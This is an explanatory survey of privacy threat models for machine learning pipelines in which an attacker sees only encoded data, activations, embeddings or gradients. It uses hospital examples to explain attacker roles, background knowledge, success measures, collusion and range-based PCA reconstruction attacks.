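# Privacy threat models for attackers who see only the intermediate outputs of a machine learning pipeline

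## Pipelines in which only transformed data leaves the owner

Organisations that hold sensitive data often depend on other companies to run machine learning on it. A hospital, for example, may lack the computers to run a large diagnostic model or the staff to build one. Cloud companies sell computing power, algorithms, models and tools to such customers, which is known as machine learning as a service (MLaaS). *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) surveys these services.

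Privacy law and caution often keep the hospital from uploading its records to such a service, so engineers have built pipelines in which the hospital transforms each record on its own machines and sends out only the result. A privacy threat model for such a pipeline specifies who receives the result and what they already know, so that we can assess how much of the original record they could work out.

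The *data owner* is the person or organisation whose raw data must stay secret, here the hospital. The *provider* is the company that trains, stores or runs models for the owner. The *encoder*, f, turns each raw record x into the *intermediate output*, v = f(x), which is the data that leaves the owner.

### Some machine learning vocabulary

A neural network is a chain of *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its *weights* (adjustable numbers that set how strongly each input affects each output), and usually applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*, which the next layer takes as input. For a chest X-ray, the first list holds the brightness of every pixel, and the last might hold a single probability of pneumonia.

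*Training* means setting the weights. The computer runs the network on examples with known answers, called labels, and measures the error with a *loss* function. It then computes the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate of change in the loss for a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. *Inference* means running the trained network on a new record with the weights fixed.

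An *embedding* is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes for a text, an image or a patient, such that similar items get nearby lists. The term overlaps with "activation", but engineers tend to say "embedding" when they intend to store the list or compare it with others.

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) can serve as an encoder without a neural network. It finds the direction along which the records in a table differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. Height, weight and waist size tend to rise together, so the first direction in a table of those measurements roughly measures body size, and one number per patient keeps much of the variation in all three. An owner can send a record's coordinates along the first few directions in place of the record. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues,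 2022) lists several systems that compress their messages this way.

### Split inference

Suppose a hospital admits a patient with chest pain. Her record contains a chest X-ray, a doctor's note, diagnosis and procedure codes, and the dates of her stay.

In *split inference*, also called collaborative inference, a device in the hospital runs the first few layers of a network on the X-ray and sends the activations to a cloud provider. The provider's server runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. He, Zhang and Lee point out in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems* that designers chose where to cut the network by weighing speed, energy use and memory. Those considerations favour a short first part. In practice the device computes only a few convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image), so the X-ray goes through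 little computation before the provider receives the activations.

Language models work similarly. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a client that breaks a text into L tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each one, runs the first few blocks of the model, and sends the server a table with L rows and D columns. If the doctor's note goes through this pipeline, the provider receives one row of numbers for each token. The paper's test cases include 7,321 real dialogues between patients and doctors, averaging about 112 tokens.

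They describe the activations as the only information about the input that the server observes. This slightly understates the leakage, because the server also generates the reply, and a reply about managing angina reveals a good deal about the question.

### Outsourced training on encoded records

Privacy regulation makes it hard to pool patient data across hospitals, so few medical datasets are public and most machine learning researchers never get to work on them. To address this, Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) proposed a scheme in *NeuraCrypt*. The hospital builds a small network with random weights, keeps the weights secret, passes every X-ray through the network, and publishes the encoded images with their diagnostic labels. Anyone may then train a new model on them.

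The hospital uses a secret network to encode each patient's X-ray as a shuffled set of vectors, one per image patch, and releases them with the diagnosis unencoded. A model trained on this data works only on images encoded with the same network, so the hospital has to encode each new X-ray before the model can read it. This gives outsiders who build a model a reason to come back to the hospital.

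Segalini, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *Decoy*, consider the reverse case, where the inputs are public and the values to be predicted are secret. In one example, a hospital wants to use published air quality data to forecast when demand for heart and circulatory care will peak, without revealing its admission records. The hospital encodes its series of admissions with a private encoder and sends the provider air quality readings paired with the matching encoded admissions. The provider trains a model to predict the encoded values from the readings. When new readings arrive, the provider returns an encoded prediction, which the hospital decodes locally.

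The provider in this arrangement knows the type of encoder the hospital uses, but not its parameters, and it knows a range that contains the true values. It also holds the whole encoded dataset, so it can look for patterns across records, for example by running PCA.

### A hosted database of text embeddings

Embeddings make it possible to search text by meaning rather than by keyword. A hospital can compute an embedding for each doctor's note and store it in a vector database, often one that another company hosts. When a clinician asks a question, the system computes an embedding for it too, and the database returns the notes whose embeddings are closest. Many systems then pass those notes to a language model that writes an answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation.

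The patient's note becomes a single list of numbers. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used three embedding models, which produce lists of 768, 1,024 and 1,536 numbers. The first runs on the hospital's own machine. The other two are commercial services, so the hospital must send the note itself to the company that computes the embedding. In that case, only the database host is limited to seeing the transformed data.

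Split inference can in principle discard its activations once the answer is returned, whereas a vector database is built to store vectors. Elaasar and Lopes mention copies in caches, traffic between services and stolen storage, any of which gives the vector to someone who never had the text.

### Vertical federated learning

In federated learning, several parties train a model together while each keeps its data on its own systems. In the more familiar, horizontal form, each party holds the same kind of data about different people. In *vertical* federated learning (VFL), the parties hold different data about the same people. *BVFLMSP* (Kar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applies VFL to cancer patients whose clinical data and molecular test results are held by separate institutions. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Health Insurance Fraud Detection Using Vertical Federated Learning* (Raghi, Paramarthalingam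 and colleagues, 2025) divides a public dataset of insurance claims between a hospital and an insurer. The hospital's side has diagnosis codes, procedure codes, physicians and length of stay, the insurer's side has reimbursements and deductibles, and both have patient and claim identification numbers.

Suppose the insurer also holds the labels, that is, which past claims were fraudulent. The standard training procedure, as Liu and colleagues set it out, then runs as follows:

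1. The two parties find the patients they have in common, using a cryptographic technique called private set intersection that hides everyone else.
2. The hospital runs its own network on the chest-pain patient's codes and dates, and sends the resulting embedding v to the insurer.
3. The insurer combines v with the output of its own network for the same patient, makes a prediction, compares it with the label, and updates its part of the model.
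4. The insurer computes how the loss would change if v changed, written ∂ℓ/∂v, and sends this gradient back.
5. The hospital uses the gradient to update its own weights θ.

Step 5 works by the chain rule. Over a batch of patients i, the hospital needs

∂ℓ/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂vᵢ)(∂vᵢ/∂θ).

The insurer supplies the first factor, and the hospital can compute the second without help. The parties repeat steps 2 to 5 until the model stops improving. They must also cooperate on every later prediction, because neither has the whole model.

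Data therefore crosses the boundary in both directions. The embedding depends on the patient's diagnoses, and the gradient depends on the insurer's label, so each party has private data to protect from the other.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that VFL is riskier than horizontal federated learning. A VFL embedding comes from one pass over one person's data, whereas the model update a horizontal participant sends blends many records over many steps. The insurer also knows whose embedding it receives, because the patients were matched in step 1.

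### Why people expected these pipelines to protect privacy

The usual privacy argument for these pipelines is that the raw data stays with its owner. *Federated Learning* (2023), a blog post by Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), applied this argument to VFL, reasoning that nobody can re-identify the patient because the representation each hospital sends is not the original data. He and colleagues quote a similar claim from earlier work on split inference, that data is better protected because the cloud receives only intermediate values. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) still describes split computing as generally considered good for privacy, but immediately adds that the intermediate data may leak.

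Keeping the raw data with its owner does not guarantee privacy. An encoder that multiplied every number in a record by three and added seven would also do this, but anyone who knew or guessed the rule could undo it. Privacy depends on whether the transformed data v, combined with what the recipient knows, determines the raw data x or comes close to determining it.

An intermediate output can be smaller than the raw input and still reveal private data. He and colleagues note that designers can make it much smaller, so it has to lose some information. But the lost information may be of no interest to an attacker. Neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are nearly the same, so a much shorter description can still be enough to reconstruct the picture. For text, the intermediate output is often no smaller than the input. Elaasar and Lopes tested sentences of 60 to 80 characters, which take up less than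 a tenth of a kilobyte, while an embedding of 1,536 numbers at four bytes each takes up about six kilobytes. The table of activations in a split language model is also larger than the note it came from.

There is also reason to expect in advance that the intermediate output will leak information, because it has to be useful. If v carried no information about the patient's lungs, the provider could not find her pneumonia. Segalini and colleagues write that the patterns that make learning possible may also let the provider estimate the original values.

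That conflict can be avoided in theory. Yala and colleagues proved that if a hospital picked its encoder at random from all one-to-one mappings of images to images, the encoded images would reveal nothing beyond what the labels reveal, but no model could learn from them. They also proved that mappings which shuffle images only within each diagnosis would be perfectly private and still learnable. But nobody can construct such a mapping without already knowing every possible image and its label. As a practical substitute, they used a random network, which had no such proof of privacy. Within months, *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021) gave an algorithm that matched encoded images to their originals.

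Measurements can also mislead here. *As We May Search* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a clinician's search query should leave the device only as an embedding of 384 numbers. It reports that 0% of the tokens left the device in a test on 285 legal and clinical queries. That figure would be 0% for any embedding, even one that anyone could decode, because a vector contains no tokens. A more relevant result is that none of 708 sensitive names and terms could be reconstructed from the vectors. But the paper states that the method gives no formal guarantee, and it leaves open how large the risk is, whether or not the attacker knows which encoder produced the vector.

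The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), which the Spanish agency hosts on its website, also warns against assuming that the data exchanged in federated learning is anonymous, and asks for a technical and legal analysis of each case.

### How this attacker differs from the usual one

Much of the literature on machine learning and privacy concerns a different attacker, an outsider who queries a finished model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists four privacy attacks in its taxonomy: reconstructing training data, inferring whether a given record was in the training set, inferring properties of that set, and copying the model. Vassilev, presenting the taxonomy, defined a privacy compromise as learning about training data or model parameters, and counted query access among the attacker's capabilities. The typical privacy attack on a language model uses crafted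 prompts to extract memorised text.

An attacker in any of the four pipelines does not need the model to have memorised anything. The secret is often the record being processed at that moment. The chest-pain patient may have come in this morning, long after training ended, and the network that reads her X-ray may have been trained without any real patient's data, but the provider still receives her activations. He et al. therefore define privacy as the confidentiality of an individual raw input and exclude training-set membership from their threat model. In outsourced training and VFL, the secret records are training data, but the attacker works from their encoded form and need not extract them from a finished model.

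The attacker does not have to break in either. Luqman and colleagues document that cloud companies encrypt data in storage and on the network. This stops eavesdroppers, but it does not protect against a provider that is the intended recipient and computes on the decrypted activations.

This attacker is *query-free*, which makes it weaker in one respect. It cannot submit inputs to the encoder and does not know the encoder's parameters. An attacker with *query access* could submit its own X-rays, record the outputs, and use the pairs to learn how to run the encoder backwards. He and colleagues treat the query-free attacker as the least capable of those they consider, but still allow it a collection of samples similar to the secret ones, since anyone can gather pictures of faces or find some medical records.

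## How the threat model is defined: view, knowledge, powers and goal

Calling an attacker query-free rules out one capability but doesn't specify the attacker's knowledge, goal or other powers. The provider that receives the chest-pain patient's activations may hold a million other X-rays or none. It may want to reconstruct her whole image or only to find out whether she has a pacemaker. It may follow the agreed procedure or tamper with it. Researchers must specify these points before anyone can test a claim that a pipeline is private, and they do so in different ways.

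*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a threat model by seven items: the attacker's objective, role, capability, optimisation (whether it adapts to earlier responses), interaction with the model, knowledge of the model, and knowledge of the data. (SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a survey that organises a field's definitions. Several works below have the same short title.) For an attacker that receives only intermediate outputs, it is easier to regroup these items as role, view, background knowledge, powers and goal, and to add a measure of success.

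### Role and view

The role is the attacker's place in the pipeline. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) distinguish insiders, who take part in the training, from outsiders, who can only intercept communications between participants, and consider insiders more harmful. The provider and the VFL participant are both insiders.

The *view* is the exact set of messages the attacker receives, and it varies a lot between roles:

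| Attacker | Messages it receives | What else it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider in split inference | Activations, record by record | The later layers and the final answer |
| Provider training on encoded records | The whole encoded dataset at once | The unencoded half of each example, and the model it trains |
| Host of a vector database | One embedding per document and per search | Possibly nothing |
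| Active party in VFL | An embedding of each shared person, in every training round | The labels, its own features, the top of the model |
| Passive party in VFL | A gradient for each embedding it sent | Its own features and encoder |

Some VFL systems add a separate coordinator. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, it learns the gradients each participant shares, the loss, and each participant's partial output whenever someone requests a prediction. In the insurance fraud example, the insurer is also the coordinator, so it has the coordinator's view as well as its own data and labels.

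Researchers usually call an attacker "white-box" if it knows the model's internals and "black-box" if it does not. Neither term specifies the attacker's view. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed attacks on services that explain their predictions, and found the term "black-box" applied to services that disclose very different things. Some return only a predicted class. Others also return the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input, and for a linear model one such gradient reveals all the weights. In one experiment it cites, with the parameters hidden in both cases, ten gradient queries were enough to copy a small image classifier to 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries that returned class labels.

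They also recommend naming the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. In split inference, the hospital is the caller, the patient is the data subject and the service provider is the adversary.

### Background knowledge, powers and goal

Background knowledge, written K, is whatever the attacker knows apart from its view. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) splits it into knowledge of the population and knowledge of the dataset. For example, a provider knows something about the population if it has downloaded a public collection of chest X-rays, and something about the dataset if it knows that one of its employees was scanned on Tuesday and has a copy of the scan. K also includes what the attacker knows about the encoder's design, such as "a secret rotation" or "two convolutional layers".

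The basic distinction among powers is between honest-but-curious and malicious attackers. An honest-but-curious attacker follows the protocol but uses everything it receives, while a malicious one departs from the protocol, for instance by sending back crafted gradients. Authors do not always use these terms in the same way. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) uses the term "malicious participant" in its abstract, but the participant in its threat model strictly follows the protocol and is therefore honest-but-curious.

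Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) observe in *SoK* that most formal definitions set no limit on the attacker's computing power. This assumption fits a provider that has stored v, because it can work on v offline for years. The owner has no way to slow it down, as a company could by capping the number of queries.

The attacker's goal can be to reconstruct the whole record, infer one of its attributes, infer its label, or establish membership, meaning whether a person's record is in the dataset. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example when the dataset consists of patients with one infectious disease. An attacker that reconstructs a record accurately can also read its attributes, but inferring an attribute doesn't require reconstructing the record. A defence may therefore prevent the provider from recovering an X-ray and still let it detect a pacemaker.

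### The guessing game

Cryptographers define security through games between a challenger and an adversary, and Salem and colleagues apply this method to machine learning. Their games concern the training data of a finished model. A version for intermediate outputs is short:

1. The challenger, standing in for the data owner, fixes an encoder f and draws a record x from a distribution D.
2. It computes v = f(x).
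3. It gives the attacker v and the background knowledge K.
4. The attacker returns a guess, x̂ = A(v, K).
5. The challenger scores the guess with a function s(x, x̂), for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

An attacker who holds a whole encoded dataset receives v₁, …, vₙ in step 3. If the attacker wants only an attribute, step 5 compares only that attribute.

The attacker's success S is its average score over many rounds. This number means little alone. If 95% of a hospital's patients have no pacemaker, an attacker that always answers "no pacemaker" is right 95% of the time without looking at v. So we need the *prior-only baseline* G, the best average score an attacker could get from K alone. Salem and colleagues then define the advantage as

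Adv = (S − G) / (1 − G),

which is 0 if v did not help and 1 if the attacker is always right.

Cummings and colleagues treat the baseline as a second attacker, which the evaluator should describe as carefully as the real one. Oksuz and colleagues add that the two attackers should differ only in the signal under study. Many of the papers they reviewed gave the attacker both an explanation and a better search strategy, so readers can't tell how much the explanation contributed. A similar problem arises in split inference, where the provider learns the diagnosis by computing it. To measure what the activations leak, the evaluator should give the baseline attacker the diagnosis as well.

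The choice of x in step 1 determines whose risk the game measures. If x is drawn at random, the game measures the average patient's risk. If the attacker picks x, it measures the worst case, which includes patients with unusual records. If x is fixed in advance, it measures that particular patient's risk, but the game must still leave part of the answer to chance. Salem and colleagues point out that if the whole answer is fixed, some attacker has it built in and wins without doing anything.

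### Three meanings of "no query access"

"No query access" may mean that the attacker cannot *choose inputs*, for example by submitting an X-ray and looking at the result. It may also mean that the attacker has no *known pairs* of raw records and their intermediate outputs, or that it does not know the encoder's *parameters*.

An attacker that doesn't query the model may still know a lot about it. Duddu and colleagues define "no access" as being unable to query the model while having its outputs for some inputs, so the attacker may still know some input-output pairs. The white-box attacker of He and colleagues also sends no queries, but it has the model's parameters. They consider this realistic because model owners often download a published model and deploy it unchanged. An attacker that downloads the same model can run the encoder on any input.

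An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can therefore encode inputs of its choice, which gives it known pairs of inputs and encodings. The reverse does not hold, since a few pairs that the attacker did not choose may leave most of the encoder undetermined. For an owner, promising that no outsider has both a raw record and its encoding is a much stronger commitment than promising not to offer a query interface, and it is far harder to keep.

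A query-free attacker may still have known pairs, which count as part of its background knowledge.

A small example shows how much each item matters. Suppose a record has the value A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The encoder maps A and B to 0, and C and D to 1. The attacker knows the probabilities and wants to determine the record's value.

| What the attacker has | Correct guesses | Advantage |
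|---|---|---|
| The probabilities only | 70% | 0 |
| Plus one output, encoder unknown | 70% | 0 |
| Plus many outputs, encoder unknown | 76.7% | 0.22 |
| Plus many outputs and the known pair C → 1 | 80% | 0.33 |
| Plus the encoder itself | 80% | 0.33 |

An attacker who knows only the probabilities does best by always guessing A. A single output does not help if the attacker does not know which records map to 0 and which to 1.

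Many outputs do help, because the attacker can match frequencies. If 80% of the outputs are 0, they must come from A and one of B, C and D, so the attacker guesses A whenever it receives a 0. This is right for 70% of all records. The remaining 20% of outputs are 1 and come from the other two values, but the attacker cannot tell which two. If it guesses C for every 1, there is a two-thirds chance that C is in this group, in which case C accounts for half of it. Averaged over the encoders that fit the frequencies, this guess is right for a third of the 1s, or 6.7% of all records, which brings the total to 76.7%.

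If the attacker also knows that C goes to 1, it names C for every 1 and is right half the time, which adds 10% instead of 6.7%. Knowing the whole encoder adds nothing more, because B still looks like A, and D still looks like C. In general, an attacker that knows a deterministic encoder can do no better than name the most probable record behind each output, so its success is

S = Σᵥ max { P(x) : f(x) = v }.

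In this example, one known pair gave the attacker as much information as unlimited queries. The pair A → 0 would only have confirmed what the attacker could already infer from the frequencies, and a pair the attacker gets by accident is this one 70% of the time.

The averages also don't show who is at risk. Suppose A means a healthy patient and C and D are rare diseases. The prior-only attacker never identifies a patient with C or D. Once the attacker knows the encoder, it can be certain that a patient with an output of 1 is ill, and it guesses the disease correctly half the time. Salem and colleagues mention a proposal to address this by counting an attack as successful if it is reliable for even a small number of people, whatever its average success.

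### What published definitions give the attacker

He et al. define three attacker settings in a table of capabilities, and many later papers on split inference use the same settings. "Structure" means the number and type of the encoder's layers.

| Setting | Encoder's parameters | Encoder's structure | Actual training records | Training distribution | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | needed | needed | – | – | – |
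| Black-box | – | – | needed | needed | needed |
| Black-box | – | – | – | needed | needed |
| Black-box | – | – | – | – | needed |
| Query-free | – | needed | needed | needed | – |
| Query-free | – | – | needed | needed | – |
| Query-free | – | needed | – | needed | – |
| Query-free | – | – | – | needed | – |

The attacker in the bottom row has more knowledge than the table shows, because the table has no column for the later layers of the network, which the query-free attack depends on. The provider knows these layers because it runs them, and it uses them to train a substitute encoder on its own labelled data. That data must come from the same distribution as the original training set, and He and colleagues state that the attacker cannot build the substitute without knowing this distribution.

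This attacker lacks the encoder but knows the rest of the network and what typical records look like. That reasonably describes a cloud provider running a standard image classifier. The host of a vector database may have no later layers and no labels, so results from the bottom row do not carry over to it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried to standardise such descriptions for attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Their "extra knowledge" has three components:

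- training type: static (one fixed dataset) or dynamic (data that arrives during training);
- model access: black-box or white-box;
- dataset access: no data, a similar distribution, or the same distribution.

Knowing that the dataset contains faces counts as a similar distribution. Having other images of the particular person counts as the same one.

The definition does not cover an attacker who cannot make queries. Wen and colleagues discuss mixed cases, such as an encoder that the attacker can only query, followed by layers it can read directly. They argue that results for pure black-box and pure white-box attackers bound the results for everything in between. The query-free provider falls outside that range because it cannot query even the encoder, so white-box results give an upper bound on what it can do but black-box results do not give a lower bound. Duddu and colleagues also omit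 this attacker, since their table of minimum requirements lists one query for data reconstruction.

### When there is no function to query

The encoders above are fixed rules that the owner can apply to any record, but some transformations depend on the dataset itself. PCA computes its directions from the whole table, so each patient's coordinates depend partly on the other patients' data. A method such as t-SNE, which draws a map with similar records close together, has no rule for placing a new record in its standard form. To query it, an outsider would have to get a record into the table and have the owner run the method again, which could move all the other points.

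In this version of the game, the owner releases V = F(D), where D is now the whole dataset and the target z is one of its n records. F is often a standard algorithm that anyone can download, so secrecy depends on the attacker not knowing the data.

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied an attacker that knows nearly all of it. What their data owner releases is a trained model θ = A(D), where A is the training algorithm, but the definition works equally well for a projection or a map. An *informed adversary* has

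- D₋, the dataset without the target z;
- the released output θ;
- the algorithm A, with all its settings;
- optionally, side knowledge about z, such as a collection of similar records.

This attacker does not need query access because it can rerun the algorithm. It adds a candidate record to D₋, runs A, and compares the result with the real output. If A is deterministic and the attacker has narrowed z down to two candidates, it can identify z this way unless both candidates give the same output.

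Balle and colleagues call the informed adversary unrealistic but defend using it because a defence that withstands it will also withstand anyone who knows less. It also matches the attacker assumed in differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect the output. Cummings and colleagues answer that in many real settings such an attacker is too strong to help anyone decide how much protection to use, and they define a weaker one that knows only about the population. Both positions seem right for their purposes. The informed adversary is a good test for a defence, but a successful attack by it is weak evidence of what an ordinary provider could do.

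### Measuring how close a guess comes

An evaluator can mark a guess at A, B, C or D as right or wrong, but has to measure how far a guessed X-ray or series of admissions is from the true one. The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the true and guessed values.

For images, papers usually convert it into the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels:

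PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE),

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, usually 255. Higher is better for the attacker. At 20 decibels the typical pixel is off by a tenth of the brightness range, and at 40 by a hundredth.

PSNR treats every pixel separately, so a slight overall change in brightness can cost as much as a missing tumour. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) is meant to be closer to human judgement. It compares two images x and y in small windows by brightness, contrast and pattern:

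SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)).

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. He et al. regard a reconstruction below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

Neither PSNR nor SSIM includes a prior-only baseline, the score an attacker would get by guessing from the training distribution alone. Chest X-rays look much alike. If they typically differ from the average chest X-ray by a tenth of the brightness range, an attacker that ignores the view v and submits the average every time scores 20 decibels, which a reader could easily mistake for a leak. On a collection of varied photographs, 15 decibels might be a real gain over guessing. He and colleagues list PSNR and SSIM for each attack in their results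 tables but don't include this baseline, so their low scores are hard to interpret.

A related problem arises in work by Wen and colleagues. Some attacks produce a set of images without indicating which original each one reconstructs, so the evaluator compares each image with the closest original. Wen and colleagues tested DeepDream, a method first built to visualise what networks have learned, on models trained on celebrity faces. Its SSIM rose from 0.079 with 1,000 training images to 0.346 with 20,000, which would pass the 0.3 threshold. Yet they judge that the method performed poorly on these faces, and with 20,000 training images its reconstructions matched fewer than 7% of the originals. At least part of the rise in SSIM probably comes from the matching, since 20,000 faces offer more chances of a near match than 1,000.

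Balle and colleagues compared their attack's reconstruction of each target with the most similar image the adversary already held. This is a demanding baseline because the adversary could not have picked that image without knowing the target. On handwritten digits, the closest image had an average MSE of 0.0232 and the attack reached 0.0089, so the attack must have extracted some information from the model. When the adversary still knew every other record but not the random weights from which training had started, the attack's error rose to 0.0695, which is worse than the baseline.

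Segalini and colleagues compute normalised mean squared error (MSE) by dividing the attacker's MSE by the MSE of always guessing the midpoint of the known range. A score of 0 means exact recovery, and 1 means the attack did no better than the midpoint guess. They report the best of several attacks for each dataset and count the midpoint guess among them, so the score cannot exceed 1. This tends to overstate the leak, because a real attacker would not know which attack had worked best.

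The midpoint is the right baseline for an attacker that knows only the range, but it is too easy to beat for one that knows more. Suppose a hospital admits between 0 and 100 heart patients a day, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Always guessing 50 gives an MSE of 30² + 5² = 925, and always guessing 20 gives 25, so an attacker that works out only the average gets a normalised score of 25/925 ≈ 0.027. That attacker has learned something if it started with only the range, but nothing if the hospital publishes its average in its annual report.

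Even a well-chosen baseline does not determine how much leakage is too much. Balle and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car, where recovering a legible licence plate is a breach even if the attack reconstructs the background badly. They regard the choice of error measure and threshold as a policy question that depends on what would harm the person concerned.

### Collusion

All of these definitions assume that the attacker acts alone. Suppose the provider of a split-inference service has a second customer, a small clinic that runs the same encoder on its own device. A clinic employee submits an X-ray and tells a friend at the provider which one it was. The friend looks up the activations in the server's logs, and together they have a known pair of input and activations. If they repeat this with images of their choice, the provider effectively has query access to the encoder.

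Duddu and colleagues describe collusion as one attacker's results supplying what another attacker lacks. They suggest that attackers could sell such results or share the cost of getting them. In one experiment, the attacker tried to work out the make-up of a model's training data, for example whether 45% or 55% of the faces in it were men. To do this, it had to practise on imitations of the target model. With imitations it had trained independently, it was right 70% of the time on one set of faces and 55% on another (random guessing would give 50%). When a partner supplied imitations made by querying the target, accuracy rose to at least 98% on the first set and 91% on the second.

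That attack used a model's final predictions and did not reconstruct anyone's record, but a good imitation of the target is what the query-free provider lacks. When the partner instead supplied reconstructed training records, the gain was smaller. A standard measure of success at inferring a sensitive attribute, on which chance scores 50, rose from about 69 to 74 on one dataset and from 63 to 67 on the other.

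Duddu and colleagues also note that an attacker with white-box access has no use for a partner who can copy the model. Collusion therefore matters most for weak attackers, and an attacker who cannot make queries is one of the weakest. An owner that relies on the provider being unable to make queries needs to consider who else can use the same encoder and whether any of them might collude with the provider. Giving each hospital its own secret encoder, as NeuraCrypt does, makes the clinic's pairs useless against the hospital, but it does not protect against a patient of the hospital who has a copy of her own X-ray and can tell the provider which encoded record is hers.

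## Background knowledge: from a value range to known pairs

A known pair, such as a patient's own X-ray and its encoding, is one of several kinds of background knowledge. To compare these kinds, suppose a hospital encodes all its records with one secret key and sends the encodings to a provider for training. The provider knows the type of encoder but not the key, and it cannot make queries.

The simplest such key is a secret orthogonal matrix M. The hospital writes each record as a list of n numbers, x, and sends y = Mx. Multiplying by M rotates all the records around the origin and may also reflect them. This changes the numbers in a record but keeps its length and its distance from every other record. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, explain that this appealed to data owners because methods that group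 records by distance find exactly the same groups in the encoded data as in the original, so the owner loses no accuracy. They also accept that an attacker with no prior knowledge can do very little against it, but most attackers have some.

### A valid range

Almost any provider can work out a range for the secret values. For example, a hospital's daily admissions cannot be negative, and its number of beds limits how high they can go. In the forecasting scheme of Segalini and colleagues, the secret records are short series of values such as daily admissions, and the provider knows only that every value lies between a and b.

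Their *range-only PCA attack* estimates the level of each series, meaning its average value. Busy and quiet weeks often differ more in level than in anything else, and an encoding that is useful for forecasting tends to keep that difference. The provider runs PCA on the encoded series and gives each one a score pᵢ, its position along the direction of greatest variation. It then stretches the scores to fill the known range:

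ĥᵢ = a − Δ + (b − a + 2Δ)(pᵢ − p_min) / (p_max − p_min).

Here Δ is the amount by which the provider's range is too wide at each end. The provider guesses the constant value ĥᵢ for the whole series.

Suppose three weeks averaged 20, 30 and 70 admissions a day, and their scores are −2, −1 and 3. A provider that knows the range is 20 to 70 recovers all three averages exactly. One that wrongly believes the range is 10 to 80 gets 10, 24 and 80.

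In this example the scores are an exact linear function of the levels. More generally, suppose some shift and rescaling brings every score within e of its true level, and the true levels reach both a and b. Then the attack's error is at most 2e + Δ for every record. The lowest and highest rescaled scores are each within e of the ends of the true range, so stretching them to the provider's range moves any score by at most e + Δ, in addition to its existing error of at most e.

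PCA does not determine the sign of the direction it finds, so the scores could equally have been 2, 1 and −3. The provider would then estimate 70, 60 and 20, which are the correct values flipped within the range. Segalini and colleagues computed both versions and reported the better one, so their results assume that the provider knows one bit beyond the range, the correct sign. A real provider could often guess the sign, for example by checking whether the series goes up or down on public holidays.

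They also derived a condition under which the scores follow the levels. Let ρ be the largest variation along any one direction that the levels do not explain, divided by the variation that they do explain. If ρ is below 1, the root-mean-square error in the levels, after choosing the right sign, is at most

C + σρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the levels and C is the error from stretching the scores to the wrong range. At ρ = 0.6 the second term is 0.75σ, so the guarantee is already weak. A secret rotation doesn't change ρ. It turns the direction of greatest variation along with everything else, and PCA finds that direction wherever it points.

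Segalini and colleagues tested existing encodings on four public collections of time series: FaceDetection and FingerMovements (brain recordings), Heartbeat (heart sounds) and PEMS-SF (road traffic). In each, they treated one channel as secret, gave the provider the others, and cut the series into windows of 32 time steps. One of the encodings, SiloFuse, uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and restore it. The owner keeps the network and sends out the compressed data. The scores below are averages over the four datasets. A score of 1 is no better than always guessing the midpoint of the range.

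| Encoding | What the owner does | Main attack | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiloFuse | Compresses with a private autoencoder | Range-only PCA | about 0.67 |
| Random projection | Multiplies by a secret random matrix | Range-only PCA | about 0.67 |
| Geometric perturbation | Applies a secret rotation | Range-only PCA | 0.61 |
| Additive noise | Adds random noise to each value | Predictor denoising | 0.05 |

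The first three scores show modest leaks. The attack removed 33% to 39% of the error of a very crude guess, and it can recover only the level of a window, not the pattern within it. The provider also had an unusually good range, which the researchers took from the true minimum and maximum and rounded slightly outward. Still, a nonlinear neural network did no better than multiplication by a random matrix. On the same test, no range-only attack beat the midpoint guess against two of the four versions of Decoy, the researchers' own encoding.

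### Noise that the provider's own model removes

The much lower score for additive noise comes from a different attack. Suppose the hospital sends Z = Y + η, where Y is the true series and η is random noise with an average of zero. The provider trains a model to predict Z from the public inputs X, such as air quality readings. The best possible prediction, measured by squared error, is the average of Z for the given inputs, and

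E[Z | X] = E[Y | X] + E[η | X] = E[Y | X].

The provider can use its model's predictions as reconstructions. If days with very polluted air bring 60 admissions on average, and the noise typically changes each figure by 30, the noise almost cancels out over a thousand such days and the model predicts about 60. Additive noise leaves the predictions in admissions per day, whereas a secret rotation would encode them.

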